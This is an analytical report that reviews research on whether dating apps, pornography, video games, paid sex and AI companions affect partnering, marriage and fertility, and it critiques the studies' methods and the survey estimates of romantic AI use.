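Suppose a woman has long spent 50% of her free time on close relationships, which gives her a closeness of 3.33. She starts talking to an AI companion and cuts that share to 45%. Her closeness gradually falls to 3.0, which lowers her modelled chance of a birth by about 1% after one year, 5% after five and 9% eventually. Companions could therefore look harmless in early data even if they weren't. If all the time she spends with the companion came from watching television instead, her closeness wouldn't change.

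The fitted model also gives a reason to think the effect would be small. In the model, better technology makes an hour away from relationships more attractive, but only up to a limit. The published parameters imply that this attraction had reached about 75% of its maximum in 2007 and 98% in 2024. If an AI companion is just a better kind of phone entertainment, it could reduce closeness only slightly further.

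That result isn't very reassuring, because the model leaves out the main reason to worry about AI companions. People in the model value closeness to a partner only because it makes having a child more likely. The model therefore can't represent a lonely man who would have gone on dates to find someone to talk to, but now talks to a chatbot. To include him, it would need to let people enjoy closeness for its own sake and let a companion replace some of that enjoyment.

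In Hudson and Moscoso Boedo's model, teenagers want to be wherever their friends are. Once enough of them are on their phones, meeting in person becomes less attractive for the rest, and the whole group can switch quickly. An AI companion doesn't become more useful when a user's friends get one too, so its use might spread more gradually than phone use. But if enough of those friends stayed in with their companions, someone who preferred going out would have fewer people to go out with.

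## Dating websites and apps

Companies built dating websites and apps to help people find partners, whereas television and smartphones changed family life as a side effect. Dating sites and apps are therefore a more direct test of whether making it easier to meet leads to more couples. By 2017 more than a third of new American couples were meeting online, but there is little sign that more couples were forming.

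### How couples meet

*Disintermediating your friends* (Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen, 2019) uses two national surveys in which about 5,400 Americans described how they met a partner of the other sex. The table compares couples who met in 1995, when web browsers were new, with couples who met in 2017.

| How the couple met | 1995 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 2% | 39% |
| Through friends | 33% | 20% |
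| In a bar or restaurant | 19% | 27% |
| Through work | 19% | 11% |
| Through family | 15% | 7% |
| At school | 10% | 5% |
| At college | 9% | 4% |
| Through neighbours | 8% | 3% |
| At church | 7% | 4% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some couples fit more than one row. For instance, the rise in the share of couples meeting in bars and restaurants comes entirely from couples who first met online and then went for a drink. Meeting online overtook introductions by friends around 2013. In the later survey, almost 90% of the couples who met online had been complete strangers, so the internet was mostly replacing introductions by friends.

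These figures are shares of the couples who formed, so they don't show whether the number of couples changed. The share of Americans aged 30 to 49 living with a spouse or partner changed little, from 72.9% in 1995 to 72.2% in 2009, according to the supplementary tables to *Searching for a Mate* (Rosenfeld and Thomas, 2011). The married share fell by about three percentage points, but a rise in unmarried couples offset most of that. Online dating could still have had an effect, since the share living with a partner might have fallen without it, and many people in this age group had found their partners before dating sites were common.

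Couples who met online don't seem to have been less committed. *Marriage, Choice, and Couplehood in the Age of the Internet* (Rosenfeld, 2017) followed American couples from 2009 to 2015. After adjusting for other differences, those who had met online broke up at a rate of about 7.0% a year, compared with 7.3% for those who had met offline. Couples who met through dating sites also married sooner. Among couples who stayed together, half of those who met through dating sites had married within three to four years, while it took more than ten years for half of those who met offline to marry.

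That comparison includes only 13 marriages between people who met through dating sites, although a larger set of past marriages shows the same pattern. Rosenfeld accepts that selection could explain the whole difference, because people who are ready to marry may choose dating sites. The study also begins with existing couples, so it leaves out everyone who searched the same sites and found nobody. All the couples met before April 2009, when swiping apps did not yet exist.

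One reason dating sites and apps may not have produced more couples is that most people could already meet someone without them. If a woman finds a boyfriend on an app in March instead of through a friend in September, she has a partner sooner, but the eventual number of couples is the same. People with few potential partners nearby, such as those looking for a same-sex partner, have more to gain. About 65% of same-sex couples who met in 2017 met online.

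### Tinder on American campuses

Tinder shows its users one nearby person at a time. Users swipe right on people they like and left on the others, and two people can exchange messages only if both swiped right. Use grew quickly after the company added swiping in May 2013 and released an Android version that July.

Tinder first promoted its app through fraternities and sororities, the social clubs at American colleges. Its staff gave presentations to sororities, and one student representative held fraternity parties that people could enter only if they had downloaded the app. He estimated that 80% of fraternity and sorority members at his college, Tufts, used Tinder in 2013, compared with 40% of all undergraduates.

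*The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults* (Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong, 2026) uses this marketing as a natural experiment. It draws on about 1.1 million survey responses from undergraduates at some 500 colleges between 2008 and 2019. It compares club members with other students at the same college in the same semester, and measures how the gap between them changed after Tinder's full launch. Sexual activity in the two groups had followed similar trends before the launch, which makes it more likely that Tinder caused the later change.

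| | Average for all students | Change for club members relative to other students |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual partners in the past year | 1.5 | +0.22 |
| Had sex in the past year | 67.4% | +3.1 points |
| In a relationship | 47.3% | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Living with a partner | 11.4% | −0.3 points (not significant) |
| Sexually assaulted in the past year | 8.7% | +1.9 points |

Club members had more sexual partners, but they were no more likely to be in a relationship, and their relationships were neither better nor worse. The estimates rule out a large change. The margin of error for the share in a relationship runs from about −0.4 to +1.2 percentage points. If the launch raised use by 40 points more among members than among other students, as the Tufts figures suggest, the effect on each additional user would be two and a half times as large, or at most about 3 points.

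The results fit a theory by Antler and colleagues, who predicted that if meeting partners became easier, people would spend less time with each one and date more of them before marrying.

Tinder also made sexual activity more unequal, especially among men. The share of students with more than one partner in a year rose by 3.2 percentage points, or about 12% relative to the average. The share with more than eight rose by 0.6 points, or about 35%. Büyükeren and colleagues call the most active students "superstars". Inequality rose even though the share with no partners fell. However, fraternity members already had plenty of parties where they could meet women, and less sociable men may have had a different experience.

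This inequality also matters less for unions than for sex. A man can have nine sexual partners in a year, but he will usually live with only one person at a time. The other eight women remain available to other men, unless they wait for him to commit.

Büyükeren and colleagues found a more favourable result when they compared whole colleges, assuming that Tinder spread further where more students belonged to clubs. At those colleges, students outside the clubs became more likely to live with a partner after Tinder launched. Raising a college's Tinder use from the 25th percentile to the median would increase the share of all its students living with a partner by an estimated 2.1 percentage points, nearly a fifth of the average.

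That effect seems too large. The same move raises the share of people using Tinder on an average day by only 0.285 percentage points, which implies about seven extra students living with a partner for every extra daily user. This is possible, because many people use the app occasionally or delete it once they meet someone. But colleges with many fraternities may also have changed in other ways after 2013, and such changes could bias this comparison more than the one between students on the same campus.

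The students were 21 on average, and few were married, so the study can't show whether Tinder affected marriage later on.

### Marriages and divorces by county

Ershov and colleagues studied the whole adult population. They measured dating-site use on home computers from 2002 to 2013 and dating-app use on phones from 2017 to 2023, leaving out the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. They compared use in each American county with the number of marriages and divorces there the following year.

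On average, dating websites had no detectable effect on marriages, but a 1% increase in sessions on them raised divorces by 0.50%. More use by people under 35 raised marriages, which fits Bellou's finding that home broadband increased marriage among people in their twenties. More use by people over 35 raised divorces, perhaps because some were married and could now see who else was available.

A 1% increase in phone app sessions lowered marriages by 0.40% and divorces by 0.33%. Apps for serious relationships lowered marriages about as much as apps for casual dating did, but apps for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender users slightly raised marriages.

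Simply comparing counties could be misleading, because a county with many single people may have both more app use and an unusual number of marriages. Ershov and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, based mainly on dating-app use in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away. If an app becomes popular in county A for some local reason, people in neighbouring county B see more profiles and join too, which attracts people in county C, on the far side of B. Use in A can then help predict use in C.

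This method works only if conditions in county A affect marriages in county C only through dating apps. That is hard to believe, because the method depends on people dating across county lines. A factory closure in A could affect who has the money to marry in C, and single people in A could marry people in C without using an app. The full set of instruments also includes nearby counties' incomes, populations and shares of young people, all of which could affect marriages directly.

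The instrument is also weak, which means it predicts app use poorly. Its strength on a standard measure is about 2.5, and the usual rule of thumb is at least 10. With a weak instrument, a small accidental correlation can produce a large estimate, and the reported margins of error are unreliable. Ershov and colleagues warn about this. Without the instrument, they find no significant relationship between app use and marriages.

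In response, they replaced nearby counties with randomly chosen ones and found no effect, while more distant rings of counties gave results in the same direction. These checks suggest that nearby counties carry some information about local app use, but they can't show that nearby counties affect marriages only through apps. A test designed for weak instruments rejects the hypothesis that phone apps had no effect on marriages. But it also rejects that hypothesis for websites, even though their estimated effect is almost exactly zero. The most likely explanation is that some of the instruments affect marriages directly.

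The fall in divorces is another reason for doubt. Ershov and colleagues explain it partly by the fall in marriages, since people who don't marry can't divorce. But they measure both outcomes only one year after app use, and most marriages that end in divorce last much longer. A regional change that reduced both marriages and divorces, such as a fall in incomes, would explain the pattern at least as well.

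The size of the effect on marriage is also implausible. If each 1% increase in sessions lowers marriages by 0.40%, doubling sessions lowers marriages by 24% (2^(−0.40) ≈ 0.76). The reported margin of error puts that fall between about 10% and 36%. Yet the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 who had tried online dating rose from 10% in 2013 to 27% in 2015, and the number of marriages per 1,000 unmarried women was the same in 2024 as in 2011. Apps could have had a large negative effect only if some other change offset it almost exactly.

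### How easier searching could lead to fewer couples

The county estimates are weak, but the idea behind them is reasonable. In search theory, as the broadband example showed, easier searching raises people's reservation value by giving them more reason to wait for someone better.

Ershov and colleagues model three differences between dating technologies. The first is how easy it is to look at another profile, and people are choosier when it is easier. The second is the number of users. More users give each person more choice, but also more rivals and eventually too many profiles to sort through. The third is how much a profile reveals. The dating site eHarmony used to ask new members 258 questions, while a swiping app may show little more than photographs. In the model, people who know less about a candidate take more chances, so more pairs match but more of them turn out to be unsuitable.

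Compared with websites, phone apps made it easier to search for a partner and brought in more people, both of which reduce the chance that any two users match. But apps also made profiles less informative, which raises that chance. The model could therefore explain either a rise or a fall in marriages, so the estimated fall is only weak evidence for it.

A lower chance of matching with each person also doesn't necessarily mean fewer couples. The dating app Hinge reports that only 1 in 500 swipes leads two people to exchange phone numbers. At that rate, someone who looks at 100 profiles a day would get about six numbers a month, probably more than most people get at parties.

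To see how much choosier people would need to become, suppose, as before, that match values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that both people must accept each other. A dating app doubles the number of candidates each person meets, from one a year to two.

| | Reservation value on both sides | Chance that two people accept each other | Chance of finding a partner within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
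| One candidate a year | 60 | 16% | 16% |
| Two a year, same standards | 60 | 16% | 29% |
| Two a year, standards rise as the theory predicts | 65 | 12% | 23% |
| Two a year, standards rise much further | 75 | 6% | 12% |

In the third row, which assumes a discount rate of 20% a year, people respond sensibly to having more choice, and the app still helps them find partners. It reduces the number of couples only if both sides raise their reservation value above about 71, an increase more than twice as large as the theory predicts.

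People might overreact like this if the endless supply of profiles makes them think somebody perfect is a few swipes away. They might also find so many options discouraging, which psychologists call choice overload. In the best-known experiment, 30% of shoppers who saw a display of 6 jams used a coupon to buy one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24. But Rosenfeld cites a later review of shopping studies that found no such effect overall, and he doubts that findings about shopping apply to dating.

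Alternatively, apps may not double the number of candidates. If people stop going to parties because they can swipe at home, or if most matches never lead to a meeting, app users could meet fewer potential partners than before. Apps could then reduce the number of couples even if nobody became choosier.

### Why the two studies disagree

The Tinder study finds almost no effect on relationships, while the county study finds a large fall in marriages. The first follows students and the second includes adults of every age, but age alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because more app use by people under 35 also lowers marriages in the county study. The student surveys also end in 2019, while the county data continue to 2023, by which time users may have grown tired of the apps.

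Both results could be right if apps lead people to spend more years in short relationships. Few students would have been married at 21 anyway, so a delay would show up only in their late twenties. Fewer marriages in one year could then mean that people are postponing marriage, and the county study doesn't follow individuals to see whether they marry later.

The results for whole dating markets are harder to reconcile. More students lived with a partner at colleges where Tinder spread further, but fewer people married in counties where app use grew. Couples may be living together instead of marrying, or before marrying. More likely, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, since both are implausibly large.

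The comparison of students on the same campus deserves the most weight because it has far more data and because Tinder launched suddenly, which makes it possible to compare behavior before and after. It gives good evidence that Tinder increased casual sex among club members without much changing how many of them were in relationships. The evidence that apps reduced marriage is much weaker, and neither study measured births.

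### AI matchmakers and dating coaches

Tinder's makers wanted to bring people together, but its users had more sex without forming more relationships. So we can't assume that an AI product designed to create couples will lead to more of them.

AI matchmakers could change all three features of Ershov and colleagues' model. An assistant that searches thousands of profiles overnight takes almost all the effort out of looking, and it can consider people whom a user would never have reached by swiping. Both changes give users a reason to be choosier. An assistant that learns a good deal about each person, which is the purpose of Tinder's interactive questions, could also give users better information about their matches. In the model, better information makes any two people less likely to match, because they take fewer risks, but the couples who do form should suit each other better. A good matchmaker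 might therefore arrange fewer first dates and still produce as many lasting couples, so the number of dates is a poor measure of its success.

AI dating coaches could reduce how much people learn about each other before they meet. If a chatbot writes a shy man's messages, more women may agree to meet him. But once most men use one, women can learn little about a man from a witty message and have to meet him to find out what he is like. Coaching that teaches a man to hold a conversation himself doesn't have this problem.

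Researchers could also easily overestimate the benefits. Suppose a town has 1,000 single men, 300 of whom would find a partner within a year. Researchers give an AI coach to a random half, and 180 of the men with the coach find a partner, compared with 120 of those without. The coach appears to raise a man's chances by 50%, but there are still only 300 couples, because the coached men won over women who would otherwise have chosen the others. To detect this effect, researchers would need to give the coach to everyone in some towns and nobody in others, then count all the couples. The college comparison in the Tinder study is a rough version of that design.

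A company may design an AI companion to keep users at home, but some of those users will also use dating apps, which can have the opposite effect. In the earlier example where the other person always says yes, a companion lowered the yearly chance of finding a partner from 40% to 35%, while meeting twice as many candidates raised it from 40% to 52%. With both, the reservation value rises to about 72 and the chance is 48%, so the dating app more than offsets the companion's effect if it really doubles the number of people its user meets.

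## Pornography, video games and paid sex

Pornography, video games and paid sex supply part of what a partner would, so they are the closest economic precedents for AI intimacy. If a cheap substitute for part of a relationship keeps people single, these goods may already have done so. But the evidence on their effects is weaker than for television or broadband because researchers have found few natural experiments.

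### Pornography and marriage

American men aged 18 to 35 who had visited a pornographic website in the past 30 days were about 7 percentage points less likely to be married than those who had not, according to *Are Pornography and Marriage Substitutes for Young Men?* (Malcolm and Naufal, 2014). The estimate is based on General Social Survey answers from 1,512 men between 2000 and 2004, and it controls for age, income, education, full-time work, religious attendance and moving away from home.

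Selection could explain that gap. The survey measured pornography use and marriage at the same time, so it can't show which came first, and an unmarried man has more privacy and perhaps more reason to watch. A shy or lonely man may watch more pornography and also have trouble finding a partner. Religious men tend to marry younger and to avoid pornography. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men, 500 are religious, of whom 10% use pornography and 60% are married. Of the other 500, 50% use it and 40% are married. Even if pornography has no effect on marriage in either group, 43% of users are married, compared with 53% of non-users. Controlling for attendance at religious services reduces this problem, but two men who both attend once a month can hold very different views on sex and marriage.

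Malcolm and Naufal tried to remove such differences with an instrumental variable, the size of the place where a man lived, because cities had better internet access. The estimated effect then grew to between 63 and 532 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. No effect on a probability can exceed 100 points. (The 63-point figure describes the slope for an average man. Malcolm and Naufal put the effect of going from non-use to use at about 40 points with the same method.)

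The largest estimate comes from comparing cities with the countryside. Each step from city to countryside on a ten-step scale goes with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in reported pornography use. The estimate implies that each step also goes with a rise of about 2.1 points in the share of men who are married. Dividing this rise by the fall in pornography use gives 5.3, or 530 points. This attributes the whole remaining difference in marriage between cities and the countryside to pornography, though housing, jobs and local customs also differ. Malcolm and Naufal acknowledge that their case for ruling out such influences is weak.

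The instrument, city size, is also a poor predictor of pornography use. The paper reports an instrument strength of 12.1, above the usual minimum of 10, but that figure seems to describe the whole equation, including age and the other controls. The published coefficient and its margin of error imply a strength of about 3.3 for city size alone.

The method that gives a 63-point reduction in the chance of marriage for pornography also gives a reduction of 59 points for visiting a finance or news site and 57 for a health site. Those sites are unlikely to keep men single, which suggests that the estimates at least partly reflect other differences between the men who visit them and those who don't. Religious websites go with a higher chance of marriage, and Malcolm and Naufal take this as a sign that pornography has an effect. It could equally mean that men who visit religious websites are more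 religious than their attendance suggests.

Following people over time gives better evidence, since it shows which came first. Perry and Longest (2019), in *Does Pornography Use Reduce Marriage Entry During Early Adulthood?*, followed 1,691 Americans from their teens into early adulthood. Men who used pornography most were less likely to marry than moderate users, but not significantly less likely than men who used none. If pornography simply replaced marriage, men who watched more should have married less at every level of use. Among women, pornography use was not associated with marriage. Religiosity made no difference to the link among men, although Perry and Longest had expected a stronger one among religious men, for whom marriage is the accepted route to sex.

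This curved pattern could reflect an effect of heavy use, but it could also reflect selection. Some men who watched no pornography may have had little interest in sex or relationships, while heavy users may have included more men who were already struggling to date. Ellwood (2020), in *Use of pornography among single men is linked to an increased desire*, describes a study by Samuel Perry in which single men who used more pornography wanted marriage more. This goes against the idea that pornography weakens the wish to marry, but frustration could also explain it, because men who want a wife and don't have one may turn to pornography.

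Even in theory, cheaper pornography doesn't have to reduce marriage. In Malcolm and Naufal's model, it makes single life better, so a man needs a better match before he will marry. But it also makes life after a divorce better, which makes marrying less risky, and married men can use it too. AI companions could have the same mixed effects, for instance by making a bad break-up less frightening.

It would now be hard to find a comparison group of men who don't use pornography. *Landscape of Pornography Use by Men in the United States 2026* (2026), a research review by the American Institute for Boys and Men, describes pornography use as commonplace, with the highest rates in adolescence and early adulthood. Men who never use it are unusual and probably differ from other men in several ways that affect marriage.

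### Games and working hours

Between 2004–07 and 2014–17, the time American men aged 21 to 30 spent on games and other recreational computing rose by 60%, or 2.7 hours a week. They also worked less. They may have lost work and filled the time with games, or better games may have made work less attractive.

In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (2020), Aguiar, Bils and colleagues separated these explanations by estimating what young men do with extra free time when the games stay the same. They compared states and industries in which working hours changed by different amounts, for example because the 2008 recession hit some harder. When young men's leisure rose by 1%, their recreational computing rose by about 2.5%. At that rate, their extra free time could explain a 22% rise in computing. Aguiar and colleagues attribute the other 38 percentage points of the increase to better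 technology, which they estimate lowered young men's working hours by 2.2%, nearly half of the fall recorded in the time diaries. They found no such effect on older men.

*Disengaged* (Hudson and Moscoso Boedo, 2026) challenges this using the same diaries. It compares single men aged 21 to 30 without a four-year degree in 2003–07 and 2015–19. In the later period, these men spent 35 more minutes a day on games and leisure computing, 34 of those minutes alone. Their television time fell by 26 minutes and in-person socialising by 11, while paid work fell by only about 4. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo conclude that the extra screen time came from other leisure, not from work.

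The two results are closer than they look. The men worked about 280 minutes a day on average, so 2.2% is only 6 minutes. The measured fall of 4 minutes is based on about 2,400 diary days, which is too few to rule out a fall of 6. The makeup of the group also changed. The married share of young men without a degree dropped from 32% to 21%, so the later group of single men probably included some who would have been married ten years earlier. Married men work more, so including these men could hide a fall in hours among the other single men.

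Neither study measures whether games reduced marriage, but the diaries give two reasons to doubt that games were the main cause of people seeing less of each other or marrying less. First, single women without a degree cut their time with friends by 19 minutes a day, almost as much as the 20 minutes for single men without one, although the women's solitary screen leisure rose by only 7 minutes. Second, the married share of men without a degree fell by about 1.7 points a year before 2007 but only 0.6 a year afterwards, although games and phones kept improving. However, the slowdown is smaller in proportional terms, and more men stayed in education during the recession, which changed who was in the sample.

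### Is leisure worth more to single people?

In Kazuharu Yanagimoto's *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility*, which models Japan, each person divides waking time between paid work, housework and leisure. Couples pool their income but have more housework than single people, especially after a birth, and they bargain over who gets the remaining free time. The partner with the higher wage has more bargaining power.

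The value of leisure is *α · v(l)*, where *α* represents leisure technology and *l* is the share of a person's waking time that is free. As *l* grows, *v* rises more slowly. When games and videos improve, *α* rises, and a person loses more by giving up an hour of free time for a spouse or a baby.

The model explains 21.1% of the decline in marriage since the late 2000s and 73.1% of the decline in fertility, but only when three changes act together. People often misread this result and credit the full figures to leisure, as Hudson and Moscoso Boedo do.

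| Change between 2005–09 and 2019–23 | Share of marriage decline explained | Share of fertility decline explained |
|---|---|---|
| Better leisure technology | 4.9% | 28.0% |
| Higher wages for women | About 0 | About 0 |
| More equal sharing of housework | 19.2% | 49.6% |
| All three together | 21.1% | 73.1% |

The rows don't add up exactly because the changes interact. More equal housework lowers marriage in this model because men earn more on average, so an hour of a husband's housework costs the couple more income than an hour of a wife's. An October 2025 draft of *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* put the combined figures at 22.0% and 65.8%, so the fertility share changed by seven points between versions.

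Even the smaller leisure figures are uncertain, because Yanagimoto doesn't measure the quality of games or other leisure technology. He picks the value of *α* that gives single men in the model as much free time as single men in a Japanese household survey. He therefore counts any other cause of shorter working hours as better leisure technology. The later period includes the pandemic, which may well have shortened working hours.

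Staying single also plays a smaller role in the model than the paper's title suggests. Better leisure technology lowers the share of women who marry from 84.4% to 83.9%, and lifetime births from 1.70 to 1.63 per woman. About a seventh of the fall in births comes from fewer marriages, and the rest from couples having fewer children. Yanagimoto's survey data for 2019–23 suggest a reason for this.

| Hours of leisure a week, out of 112 waking hours | Men | Women |
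|---|---|---|
| Single, with a job and no children | 63 | 64 |
| Married, no children | 60 | 64 |
| Married, with a child under 7 | 50 | 34 |
| Married, with older children only | 60 | 56 |

Married people without children have nearly as much free time as single people. This slightly understates the difference, because some of the married women had no job. The large loss of free time comes with having a small child, and it falls mostly on mothers. But some young Japanese people see marriage itself as a constraint. In a 2021 survey of single people aged 25 to 34, 27% of men and 31% of women gave the freedom of single life as a reason for not marrying. The most common reason was that they hadn't met the right person.

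Hudson and Moscoso Boedo tested the bargaining idea in *Wide and Shallow* with about 244,000 American time diaries. They argue that if couples have to compromise over leisure, married people should have less of every kind. Married people did spend 33 fewer minutes a day on digital leisure than similar people without a partner, but they spent 1.9 more minutes socialising in person. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo take the extra socialising as evidence for their own theory of closeness and against bargaining as the main explanation.

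That is a weak test, because Yanagimoto's model has only one kind of leisure and so predicts a lower total, not a fall in each activity. A 33-minute drop in one activity and a 2-minute rise in socialising fit that prediction. The extra socialising is also tiny. It appeared only from the late twenties and was largest at ages 45 to 54, long after most people marry. Married people also have someone at home to talk to.

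### Paid sex and the value of marriage

The economists Lena Edlund and Evelyn Korn (2002), in *A Theory of Prostitution*, set out to explain why prostitution can pay so well for work that needs little formal training. They treat marriage as a source of income for women, because husbands share their earnings and get, among other things, children they can recognise as their own. They assume that a woman can't be both a wife and a prostitute. She will then sell sex only if

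*pay from prostitution ≥ pay from another job + value of the marriage given up*

If a woman could earn $30,000 a year in a shop and marriage would be worth another $10,000 to her, prostitution would have to pay at least $40,000 to attract her. Anything that makes marriage more valuable to women raises the price of paid sex and reduces the number of women who sell it.

The argument depends heavily on assuming that selling sex ruins a woman's chance of marrying. If she could marry later without a penalty, she would need no compensation. The argument also requires marriage to leave women better off financially, which is less certain where they earn as much as men. And men must want something from marriage that they can't buy, or wives would have nothing extra to offer.

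*The Wages of Sin* (2009) tested the theory with data on more than 40,000 escorts in the United States and Canada. It presents their average price of $280 an hour as strong support. High prices fit the theory, but they could also compensate for danger, stigma or unpaid hours between clients. Street prostitutes in the United States earn modest wages despite greater risks of violence and disease, which is hard to explain if lost marriage prospects set the price.

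In this theory, women have to choose between marriage and prostitution, but men can marry and still pay for sex. In one survey that Malcolm and Naufal review, 36% of men who had paid for sex said they did so because it was less trouble, which suggests they used it in place of a relationship. Other research they review found clients who used it for variety alongside a stable relationship. Malcolm and Naufal also cite the economist David Friedman, who argues that laws against sex outside marriage strengthen the bargaining position of women who want to marry.

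Changes in the law would be a good test of whether paid sex competes with marriage. If it does, marriages should fall where a government legalises paid sex and rise where one bans it. However, researchers have used such changes mainly to study crime and disease, and direct evidence on marriage rates is lacking. The nearest study looks instead at how marriage affects paid sex. It compared American states that introduced unilateral divorce, which lets one spouse end a marriage alone, at different times. Arrests of women for prostitution fell by 5% to 10% after the change, according to the author's summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank. The author thinks better conditions within marriage drew some women away from selling sex, as Edlund and Korn would predict. But arrests also depend on the police, and the study doesn't show whether men who can buy sex marry less.

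A European study found that prostitution laws had a larger effect on reported rapes where men had more difficulty finding a wife or partner. This suggests that some men treat paid sex and relationships as alternative ways to get sex, but it doesn't show that they pass up a relationship because paid sex is available.

Only the part of this theory about buyers applies to AI companions. Supplying a chatbot doesn't take any woman out of the marriage market, so companions could reduce marriage only by changing what their users want from a partner.

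### Where the comparison with AI companions holds

An AI companion combines functions that these older goods mostly provide separately.

| Function | Pornography | Video games | Paid sex | AI companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual release | Yes | Rarely | Yes, with physical contact | Yes, through sexual talk and images |
| Entertainment | Some | Yes, for hours at a time | Some | Yes, through role-play and stories |
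| Conversation | No | With other players | Sometimes, for as long as the client pays | Yes, at any hour |
| Felt affection | Little | Little, except between players who become friends | Sometimes | Often the main attraction |

Pornography is the best precedent for someone who uses a chatbot only for sexual fantasy. It is cheap, private and widespread, yet there is no clear evidence that ordinary use stops men from marrying. But a chatbot can reply and adapt to its user, which may make heavy use more common, and the panel of young Americans is least able to rule out an effect on marriage among heavy users.

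Games are a closer match for a user who spends evenings on long role-play stories. Much of that time would probably replace television and other screen time, as gaming did. But games can also bring people together, because many players talk to each other while they play, whereas a conversation with a companion normally involves nobody else.

Paid sex resembles AI intimacy in that a client can get attention as well as sex without courtship or the risk of rejection. But an hour a week at $280 comes to about $14,600 a year, so few men could afford it as a regular alternative to a girlfriend. The history of paid sex therefore can't show what happens when personal attention costs almost nothing.

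Pornography, video games and paid sex are not good guides to how AI companions will affect people who feel that their companion loves them. A man can watch pornography or play games every night and still be lonely enough to go on a date, but a companion may relieve that loneliness. Some users may also feel that they are already in a relationship and that dating someone else would be disloyal, which hardly anyone feels about a video game.

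## How many people use AI for romance, and who they are

Estimates of the share of young adults who use AI for company or romance range from about 4% to about 80%. Much of that gap comes from differences in what the surveys asked.

### From any use to romance

Walter Pasquarelli, an independent researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, surveyed people in the United States and Britain. According to Axios, nearly 80% of those aged 18 to 34 had some experience with chatbots for companionship. But fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. The 80% may include a lot of ordinary chatbot use, because *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes the survey as covering experience with "AI companions or chatbots". That could include a student who had only asked ChatGPT for help with an essay.

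Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) has a similar figure for Britain, where four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion. About half of those were regular users. Only one in ten young people had had an intimate or sexual interaction with an AI companion.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as companion users, meaning that they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. These purposes include romantic chat but also entertainment, for which two-thirds of the group had used AI. Asked to describe their relationship with AI, 45% of companion users called it just a tool, like a search engine or calculator, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. When later asked directly whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said they did.

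Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, based on a survey of 5,119 adults, reports a figure for companionship much lower than the 27%, but the two surveys' results are similar for similar questions. In Pew's survey, 4% of adults and 7% of people under 30 said they ever used chatbots for companionship. A fifth of Rainie and Husser's companion users, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI for company when lonely. Another 38%, or about 10% of internet users, had asked it for advice on personal matters, and Pew's figure for emotional support or advice is also 10%.

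Far fewer people use AI for romance. Among the companion users, 9% had used AI for romantic chat, which is about 2.4% of all adult internet users. For people under 45, the share is just under 4%. In Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot*, 6.4% of American adults said they had ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot, but that could include people who feel close to one without treating it as a partner.

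### The higher estimates

The highest estimates of romantic use come from researchers at Brigham Young University and its Wheatley Institute, which promotes family, religion and constitutional government. In 2025 they asked nearly 3,000 adults whether they had chatted with an AI meant to simulate a romantic partner. The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections* reports that 31% of men and 23% of women aged 18 to 30 had done so, compared with 15% of older men and 10% of older women.

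The same article gives 19% for all adults, which is probably too high because the researchers recruited extra young people. If about a fifth of adults are aged 18 to 30, the figures by age imply a national rate of roughly 15%.

*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married, and found that 15% often chatted with a romantic AI companion and another 34% had tried it. Answers were on a four-point scale from "never" to "often", so "often" could mean every night to one person and a few times a year to another. Based on other surveys, Willoughby and colleagues believe it means at least once a month. They also cite a Gallup survey in which 10% of people aged 18 to 28 had used a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month.

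| Survey | People asked | What counted | Share | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainie and Husser | US internet users under 45 | Romantic chat in the past six months | Just under 4% | A university research centre, with help from Washington Post staff |
| Verasight | 1,000 US adults | Ever felt an emotional or romantic connection | 6.4% | A polling firm |
| Autonomy | People aged 18–24 in Britain | Ever had an intimate or sexual interaction | 10% | A research group that wants to ban sexualised companions for minors |
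| Gallup | 2,500 Americans aged 18–28 | Used AI as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month | 10% | The Walton Family Foundation and Harvard Business Review |
| Willoughby and colleagues | 2,431 partnered Americans aged 18–30 | "Often" chats with a romantic companion | 15% | Two institutes that promote marriage and family |
| Institute for Family Studies | Americans aged 18–30 | Ever chatted with a simulated partner | 31% of men, 23% of women | Researchers from the same two institutes |

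### Why the surveys disagree

The different time periods make the disagreement worse, since we'd expect fewer people to use AI for romance in one month than in six. Gallup's respondents were younger than Rainie and Husser's, which may explain part of the gap. Some people may also say they have an AI girlfriend but not think of how they use it as romantic chat.

Careless answers are another likely cause, because they inflate estimates of anything rare. Suppose 4% of people often use a romantic companion, and one respondent in ten clicks at random on a four-point scale. A quarter of the random clickers will choose "often", which adds 2.5 percentage points and brings the survey's estimate to about 6%. Willoughby and colleagues used attention checks and screened out suspected bots, which should have removed many such answers.

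Still, nearly a third of their respondents described themselves as gay, lesbian or bisexual, a high share for a national survey, and 59% were women, although the target was 52%. The report is also inconsistent about how many regular users found it easier to talk about feelings with their companion than with real people. The figure is 68% in the summary and 88% in the main text.

People can also overstate survey results when they repeat them. *Secret Soulmates* says the 2025 survey found "some regular engagement" among one in four people in their twenties, but the published figures counted anyone who had ever chatted with a simulated partner. Chen and Hiniker cite a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, in which about one in five high school students said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. Even if only 1% of students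 had had one, 19% would say yes if each student knew about the love lives of 20 others.

Embarrassment, on the other hand, lowers the estimates. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said the worst part of his AI relationship was that he couldn't tell anyone, and another lied about it to his friends. Among the regular users in Willoughby and colleagues' survey, 55% had hidden at least some of their use from their partner. People are probably more honest in an anonymous online survey than with a partner, but some will still deny using AI for romance.

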